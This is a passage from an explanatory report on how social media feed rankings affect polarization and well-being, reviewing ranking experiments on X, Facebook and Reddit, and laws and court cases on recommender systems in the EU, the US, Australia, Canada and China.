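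On each platform, the pooled figure for use matches the figure for the two "Uprank" rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes, even though the other three rankings had different effects. The reason is unclear. For X, the pooled figure is an increase of 0.32 minutes a day, but a plain average of the five separate estimates is about 0.13. It is safer to read the 0.32 as a description of the two "Uprank" rankings.

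Many people also left the experiment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis, and 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. The early departures can't have been a reaction to the new rankings, because everyone saw their normal feeds for the first two weeks. Later, people in the treated groups were about as likely to answer surveys as those in the control group, and a further check that accounted for demographics and earlier polarization found no sign of a difference.

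So dropout probably didn't create the effect, but the remaining sample was unusual. Fewer than 4% of the people who completed the screening survey were in it, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

The extension also worked only on computers, so participants' phones kept showing the platforms' normal rankings. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop or laptop, but their computer use still averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. A ranking that also covered phones might have had a larger effect.

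Visits were so short that the changes in use are larger than they look. The 0.37-minute drop on Facebook is a fall of about 7%. The extension couldn't record phone use, so people who disliked the new Facebook feed may have switched to their phones. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best available compromise between business and society. The results for X support that conclusion for desktop use, but a company would want to see phone use, advertising revenue and retention before agreeing.

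### Demoting hostile posts on X

A shorter experiment on X had found a similar effect by changing users' exposure to one kind of content. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. The study lasted ten days, with normal feeds for the first three.

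A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treated participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and placed them higher up.

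The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on the same 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The two results support each other, since a spurious effect would be unlikely to reverse when the treatment did. But both are imprecise, and the first could be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

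The group with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but emotions afterwards showed no clear difference. Time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly in either experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

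Only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts could take part, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The effect is probably smaller for people who see fewer political posts.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test several changes to Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that moved consenting users from the normal ranking to chronological order for three months. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% and 20% respectively. People on the chronological Facebook feed also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet affective polarization, issue polarization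 and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Two other changes to people's feeds had no detectable effect either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users that reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. It found no change in any of eight attitude measures. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that showing users about 70% fewer posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation made no measurable difference. The average user had seen little from such sources to begin with.

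Critics later found that the chronological test overlapped with a period when Facebook users were seeing more trustworthy news than usual, after Meta made emergency changes to its ranking. The normal feed in the comparison may therefore have been better than the feed people had before or afterwards. According to Courthouse News, Meta replied that it had been open about the emergency measures. The original researchers agreed that their results apply only to the ranking Facebook used at the time, but maintained their overall conclusions.

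Switching an algorithm off may also fail to reverse the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm both on and off, without X's cooperation, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

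Among these people, switching the algorithm on made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 42.5% of the issues they prioritised were ones Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, compared with 37.8% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their views.

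Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and people who had just switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear in their chronological feed if they switched back. This may also help explain why the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram didn't change attitudes, since participants had already chosen whom to follow under the old ranking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

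Affective polarization didn't change significantly in either direction, so a platform that judged its ranking only by people's feelings about the two parties would have missed a shift in their policy views.

### Why the results differ

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that its results differ from Meta's mostly because the experiments tested different rankings. Chronological order changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced uncivil language, which might have made people feel warmer towards opponents, but it also increased political and untrustworthy content. The extension on X, by contrast, moved only the hostile posts.

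That explanation is incomplete, because the experiments on like-minded and untrustworthy sources were also targeted. But they selected posts by who published them rather than by how the posts treated opponents. A person can see fewer posts from their own side and still see just as many that describe the other side as traitors.

The studies also differed in how much exposure participants had. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X in a browser, and about a third of the posts they saw were political. Participants in the Challenge spent less than nine minutes a day on all three sites together. The reported effects, 2.1 degrees on X and 1.5 in the Challenge, can't show whether the effect was larger on X, as one would expect, because they measure different things. The first is the change in warmth towards the other party, while the second is the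 change in the gap between feelings about the two parties, which also narrows when people cool towards their own.

The studies' results may also differ less than their headlines suggest. Judging by the published figures, Gauthier and colleagues' estimate of how switching the algorithm on affected polarization had a margin of error between 0.03 and 0.04 standard deviations, so their experiment can't rule out an effect as small as the Challenge's 0.027. The role of followed accounts doesn't explain the difference, because polarization also stayed flat among people who had just switched to the algorithm.

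Finally, every experiment measured a change from the ranking the platform used at the time. Facebook had emergency measures in force in late 2020, and X had a new owner and a different algorithm in 2023 and 2024. A researcher quoted in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* says the 2020 findings don't mean that social media didn't create polarization in the past.

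### Creators and network effects

Like companies' own holdouts, these experiments changed too few feeds to show how creators would respond. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the chronological test on Facebook and Instagram. Participants' friends also kept posting and sharing as before.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than the one in their experiment. They cite experiments in which people who became less polarized also shared less polarizing material, so changing one person's feed could improve other people's. Suppose each degree of change in a person's attitude alters what they share enough to move their contacts by 0.2 degrees on average. A direct effect of 1.5 degrees would then grow to 1.5/(1 − 0.2), or about 1.9 degrees. Politicians and journalists might also adopt a more constructive tone if it brought them more readers.

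They might instead learn to imitate it. An attack that opens with a few kind words could easily score well on a classifier that rewards compassion. Community Notes suggests caution, since its contributors became less tribal but more negative after the same change. The prediction that effects would grow is plausible but untested.

The extension in the Challenge could also rearrange only the first batch of posts a platform sent, usually several dozen. It left advertisements in place, along with videos and photos that had no text.

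An extension lets researchers run experiments independently of the platform. Meta's cooperation gave researchers access to people's phones and to detailed records, but Meta also controlled the ranking they used for comparison. Independent researchers face a milder version of this problem, because a platform can change its algorithm during their experiment without telling them.

### Who chose less polarization

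Researchers chose the Challenge's goals, and participants agreed to take part without having a say in them. Academic judges ranked the entries, and the funders included Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the classifiers behind the two "Uprank" rankings. This arrangement is normal for an experiment that people can leave by uninstalling an extension. A platform that imposed such a ranking on everyone would need better authority, especially if users enjoyed the result slightly less.

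The goal of reducing affective polarization is also open to objection. Affective polarization concerns how people feel about the two parties, whatever their reasons. Someone whose family faces deportation, or whose church school faces closure, may have good reason to feel cold towards the party responsible, and making them feel warmer towards it wouldn't obviously benefit them.

Some of the rankings also favoured moderate posts directly. Diverse Approval could show a post that the language model scored 3 out of 5 for both parties, but not one that it scored 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans. Challenging Stereotypes added no strongly partisan posts. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking penalised moral outrage. A campaigner's accurate and angry post about an injustice could lose readers under all three.

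Stray and colleagues reply that they want to "transform conflict from destructive to constructive forms", not end it or enforce consensus. They regard disagreement as a basic feature of democracy that becomes harmful when it turns into hostility, which makes compromise difficult, reduces trust and can lead to violence. On this account, the campaigner can keep every demand and argue for it without treating opponents as enemies.

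This is a reasonable goal, but a classifier for moral outrage detects tone, not whether the outrage is justified. The claim about violence is also uncertain. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence linking affective polarization to violence or undemocratic attitudes. In their own experiment, polarization fell but support for partisan violence did not detectably change.

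The case for demotion is stronger when posts support violence or undemocratic practices, as some did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. But opposition to bipartisanship, another of the eight attitudes in the study, is an ordinary political position. In an exploratory analysis, its presence in a feed predicted colder feelings towards the other party, as did the presence of partisan animosity and biased evaluation of facts.

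Chenyan Jia, one of that study's authors, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible censorship concerns. But people whose feeds moved hostile posts down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group, so for most readers demotion had nearly the same effect as removal.

A platform could avoid some of this by adding posts instead of demoting them. Add News reduced polarization without demoting angry posts, although it had the worst effect on people's reported experiences. Keeping the engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since the earlier audit of Twitter found that it amplified hostility towards opponents. Either kind of ranking shows some people's anger to more readers than other people's. The Challenge collected 196 million posts and comments that could help show whose anger its rankings demoted, but the team hadn't yet analysed the text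 when it announced its results.

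## What laws and court rulings have required

A government can impose a rule on every feed in its territory, but few have used that power to set a feed's objectives. More often, they have required companies to explain their rankings, offer an alternative ranking or stop a particular practice. The four legal tools below leave companies with different amounts of freedom.

| Tool | What the company must do | Example | What the company still decides |
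|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing an objective | Tell people what the ranking considers | EU rules on "main parameters" | The objective and the weights |
| Offering an alternative | Provide another feed alongside its own | EU rules on feeds without profiling | Its main ranking and, usually, the default |
| Forbidding an objective | Stop ranking for a certain purpose, or with certain data | California's law on feeds for minors | Everything the law doesn't forbid |
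| Requiring an objective | Rank so as to bring about a stated result | Canada's rules on promoting Canadian programmes | How to reach the result |

### Disclosing an objective

Article 27 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, in plain language.

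A company can do this without publishing any numbers. For example, it could explain that it ranks posts by predicted likes, comments and survey answers, and that comments count most because they show real interest. In the worked example of posts A and B, where a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 5, that explanation would fit both a survey weight of 0.5, which puts post B first, and a survey weight of 2, which puts post A first. Outsiders can learn far more from X's published weights, but Article 27 doesn't require X to keep publishing them.

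Regulators can check even a vague statement. If a company told users that their survey answers mattered but gave those answers a weight of zero, its statement would be false. Disclosure also doesn't require officials to decide what a good feed is.

### Offering a feed without profiling

Article 38 applies to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It requires them to offer a version of the service that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era* points out that the article does this in only 57 words. The rule restricts the data that version can use but doesn't set its objective. A platform could still comply if it ranked posts by how likely the average user is to comment and showed everyone the same angry argument.

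Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this duty in September 2025, weeks before a national election. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but returned people to the profiled feed whenever they started a new session or moved to another section of the app. People who switched also lost direct access to features such as direct messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*.

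On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that someone who moves from one part of an app to another hasn't decided to give up their earlier choice, and that making people choose repeatedly produces "choice fatigue". The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easy to find. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election.

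The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted on 29 October. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but roughly 4% of users didn't get them until mid-March.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, a company that refused to comply would reach the old limit in 50 days and the new one in 100, after which the penalty would stop growing. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million, which would have taken almost three years to reach. Meta had by then stopped contesting the breach in this appeal, but said it would contest it in full proceedings. Fabbri reports that Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court on procedural grounds.

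The case made a setting persist, but it didn't change the objective of Meta's main ranking. It also left Meta free to make the alternative less pleasant, because Bits of Freedom hadn't asked for an order about the features missing from it. Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the control at all. The European Commission doesn't seem to know, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research that would cover how often people use such options. If usage is close to the 2% or so of Bluesky's daily users who open MySky, the ruling will matter a great deal to a small group of people.

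### Changing the default

Australia's government wants to change the feeds of people who never open their settings. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that in September the government was moving ahead with a plan to make ranking algorithms opt-in, with chronological feeds as the default. If only 5% of users ever changed the setting, 5% would end up with the alternative feed under the European rule, compared with 95% under the Australian plan.

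Supporters of feeds without an algorithm expect people to see less of the content that platforms promote because it provokes users. Meta and other companies answer that users say they prefer these feeds but then use them less. Hutchinson asks whether that would be bad, since people might benefit from scrolling less even if platforms lost money.

Each side can cite the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which people on chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms but saw a larger share of untrustworthy content. A chronological default also suits a network of friends, where it shows what friends have posted, better than a video app where people mostly watch strangers. A new user of such an app who follows nobody would have an empty feed, so someone would have to choose another way to fill it.

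The effect of an opt-in law would also depend on how companies ask for consent. An app could show a large button for the personalised feed every time it opens, and most people might eventually press it. The Dutch judges objected to making users repeat a choice, and an opt-in law would need a rule against this to protect people who had said no.

### Europe's case against engagement

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA come closer to regulating the objective itself. Very large platforms must assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, used them against engagement-driven design in 2026.

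In preliminary findings in February 2026, the European Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and had relied on time-management tools that people can easily dismiss. In July it asked Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). In November it added a preliminary finding on TikTok "rabbit holes", in which someone who interacts with videos about sadness or body image is likely to get more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

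All three findings are preliminary, and TikTok disputes the two against it. It called the November finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

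The Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings against X to its first fine under the DSA, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). At that pace, decisions on the three 2026 findings, including any fines, would come between July 2027 and April 2028, not counting appeals. The fine against X concerned its paid blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data rather than its ranking.

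It is also unclear what a "less engagement-oriented" recommender would be. If a value function contains only engagement terms, halving every weight would leave every feed unchanged. Shifting weight from comments to watch time would only favour a different kind of engagement. To make the ranking depend less on engagement, Meta would have to give more weight to something else, such as quality scores or predicted survey answers. The Commission's announcement doesn't say what that should be or how much weight would be enough.

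The Verfassungsblog article argues that the demands would probably not survive in court. Authorities may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to know what it required, and the DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll, autoplay or maximising engagement. Legislators left the risk rules open-ended so that they would still apply as technology changed. But the Commission can publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, as it has for the protection of minors, and it hadn't done so for addictive design. The article acknowledges that the harm is real, and suggests that the findings may partly be an opening bid in a negotiation over voluntary changes.

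In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) is much more supportive of the Commission but also calls for clear rules. Dittmer cites Amnesty International research that found TikTok's feed could draw children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

Rabbit holes are easier to measure than engagement-orientation. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) argues that TikTok's measures should be judged by whether they reduce how often, and for how long, people get harmful runs of similar videos. TikTok says in its 2025 risk report that its software breaks up such runs, but not how much repetition the software allows. As part of its evidence that the risk has fallen, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking rules on subjects such as self-harm. That number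 can't show whether the software works. If 12 of the 20 videos someone watches are about loneliness, all 20 may still be within the rules, and TikTok would then remove none. TikTok also rates repetition as part of a broad category with risks such as extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so readers can't tell how likely it thinks rabbit holes are.

### Ranking as speech in the United States

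American courts must first ask whether a ranking is speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to counter what their politicians saw as bias against conservatives. Texas barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida restricted the demotion of posts by or about political candidates.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform makes expressive choices when it filters and orders posts by its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. A state may not override those choices to get a balance of views it prefers.

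The majority did not decide whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards are protected. A ranking by predicted clicks alone might therefore have less protection than one that also demotes hostile posts. Most large platforms mix the two, so a court would have to examine the value function to decide. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether the protection extends to companies that let an AI system decide which posts are hateful. X's use of Grok to label posts is close to her example.

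Treating a ranking as speech can also make a company responsible for it. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court drew on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, so it revived part of a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl. Companies therefore have a reason to call their ranking editorial when a state regulates it and automatic when somebody sues them.

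In 2024, California passed a law that forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and New York passed a similar law. California's definition covers feeds that choose or order posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has asked to see. Although the law calls these feeds addictive, it restricts the data that make engagement easy to maximise and does not forbid companies to pursue that goal.

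In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California's feed rule stand for the time being, reasoning that whether an algorithm expresses anything depends on the facts of each platform. But it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The law's effects will be hard to judge before 2027, because until then it covers only users a company actually knows are minors.

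### What Meta agreed to for teenagers

In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by agreeing to some changes that states had struggled to impose by law. Attorneys general from across the country had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use among children and of misleading the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August, according to the California Attorney General, and the two sides announced the settlement eight days later.

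JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists the main terms of the settlement. Teenagers will generally have two hours a day on the two apps combined and no access between midnight and 6 am. Meta must conceal like counts, limit notifications and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised. Schulze (2026) reports that only a parent can lift the daily limit. The settlement and a separate agreement with Texas could together cost Meta about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

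The optional feed is the only one of these terms that concerns ranking, and teenagers who don't choose it will presumably keep the ranking they have. The two-hour daily limit doesn't stop Meta from making that time as engaging as it can, but it reduces the reward for doing so, because a more "moreish" feed, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, can no longer keep a teenager using it all evening. EPIC complains in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal leaves the underlying data practices to be dealt with later.

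Because Meta agreed to the changes, no court had to rule on whether a state could have demanded them. Meta will hide like counts from teenagers even though judges had blocked California's rule on the same subject. A settlement can therefore go further than a statute, but it binds only the company that signs it. Meta agreed to restrict teenagers' time further, but only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, according to News From The States. The companies' problem resembles that of users in the heated feed, since each company might accept a limit that applied to all of them but fear losing teenagers to rivals if it acted alone.

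PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed the agreement on 26 August, which started a six-month period for making the product changes. The deadline is therefore late February 2027, and it is too early to know what effect the changes will have.

### TikTok under new owners

The US government changed who controls TikTok's ranking without specifying what the ranking should do. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or have the app removed from app stores. It also barred the old and new owners from cooperating on the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk that China's government could obtain Americans' data, so it didn't have to decide whether the fear of China covertly shaping the feed would have been enough to justify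 the law.

A joint venture took over in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. The new company said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

Within days of the sale, some users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of President Trump. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. An audit like Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, run before and after the sale, could have helped show whether the ranking had changed. The law addressed the risk of a foreign government influencing the feed, but it didn't require such an audit or give users a way to check how the new owners influenced it.

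### Why laws seldom require an objective

Some laws tell a recommender what to achieve, mostly where the goal is narrow or the state is willing to judge compliance. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator require services to make Canadian programmes easy to discover, though the regulator can't order them to use a particular algorithm. Officials can check this by counting the Canadian programmes on a home page. China's rules of 2022 require recommendation services to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". Positive energy can't be measured this way, so in practice officials decide whether a company has complied. The Chinese rules also use the other three tools, by requiring companies to explain how their recommendations work, let users turn off personalisation and avoid models that encourage addiction.

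A democratic legislature that wanted feeds to serve well-being or public debate would have to choose between conflicting values. Under *Moody*, an American state probably could not require a particular balance of views. Lawmakers elsewhere would still need a measure of a feed's effects good enough to justify a fine, and existing measures rarely are.

Suppose a law required a ranked feed to leave people's well-being no lower than a chronological feed would. The regulator would need fixed survey questions, because platforms have been known to search for wording that supports what they already wanted. It would also need a randomly chosen group of users who get the chronological feed, and a set date for the comparison. The date matters because entertaining content may satisfy people now while informative content may benefit them more in the long run, as *Building Human Values into Recommender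 Systems* observes.

The number of people a study needs depends on how the harm is spread among users. Ranking changes usually have small effects on average well-being, and 0.05 standard deviations is near the upper end. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 6,300 people in each group, which a large platform could easily manage. But if the feed harms 2% of users by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the study would need about 157,000 people in each group. A company could therefore pass the smaller test while seriously harming 2% of its users, so the law would have to require separate results for the people most at risk.

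A fine for a poor score would also give companies a reason to improve the score by other means, such as prompting cheerful users to answer the survey, so someone independent would have to choose the sample and ask the questions. A more modest law could require the measurement without requiring a result. Platforms would have to keep comparison groups, let outsiders survey them and publish the answers. Legislators would then know much more before deciding whether to set a target.

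### Governments' preferences and companies' preferences

Many people who dislike how companies rank posts fear government control of ranking even more. China's rules show that a state can impose its own values on recommender systems. Politicians in democracies can be tempted to do the same. When President Trump signed the order approving TikTok's sale in September 2025, he said he would make the feed entirely favourable to his own movement if he could, then added that it would treat everyone fairly. The Texas and Florida laws also came from politicians who thought their own side was losing out.

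The opposing worry is that companies already shape what people see in the way people fear governments would. Maartje Knaap of Bits of Freedom, quoted by EDRi, calls it unacceptable that "a handful of American tech billionaires determine how we see the world". There is also evidence for this worry, such as the reported boost to Musk's posts on Twitter and Meta's reversals on political content.

A company can change its recommender's weights overnight without telling anyone, but the change affects only its own service. A government has to pass a law, which opponents can read and judges can strike down. If the law stands, it can impose the same preference on every feed in the country, including those that people might have used to criticise it.

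The risk that a law will be abused therefore depends largely on what it leaves officials to decide. If a law requires an app to remember a user's setting, a court can check compliance without judging any post, and a politician would find it hard to use the rule against opponents. Articles 34 and 35 are riskier because they cover harm to "civic discourse", which is a vague standard, and officials who can fine a company billions can pressure it in private long before a judge looks at the case. Publishing precise guidelines first would reduce that danger, but it would also show companies more clearly how much they could do without breaking the rules.

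The concern about companies is strong enough to justify the safer rules now, including audits that would expose favouritism by owners and governments. Those rules wouldn't make heated feeds less hostile, because the people who enjoy them would keep choosing them. To protect the people these feeds harm, a legislature would have to define hostility, and whichever party won the next election would then control that definition.
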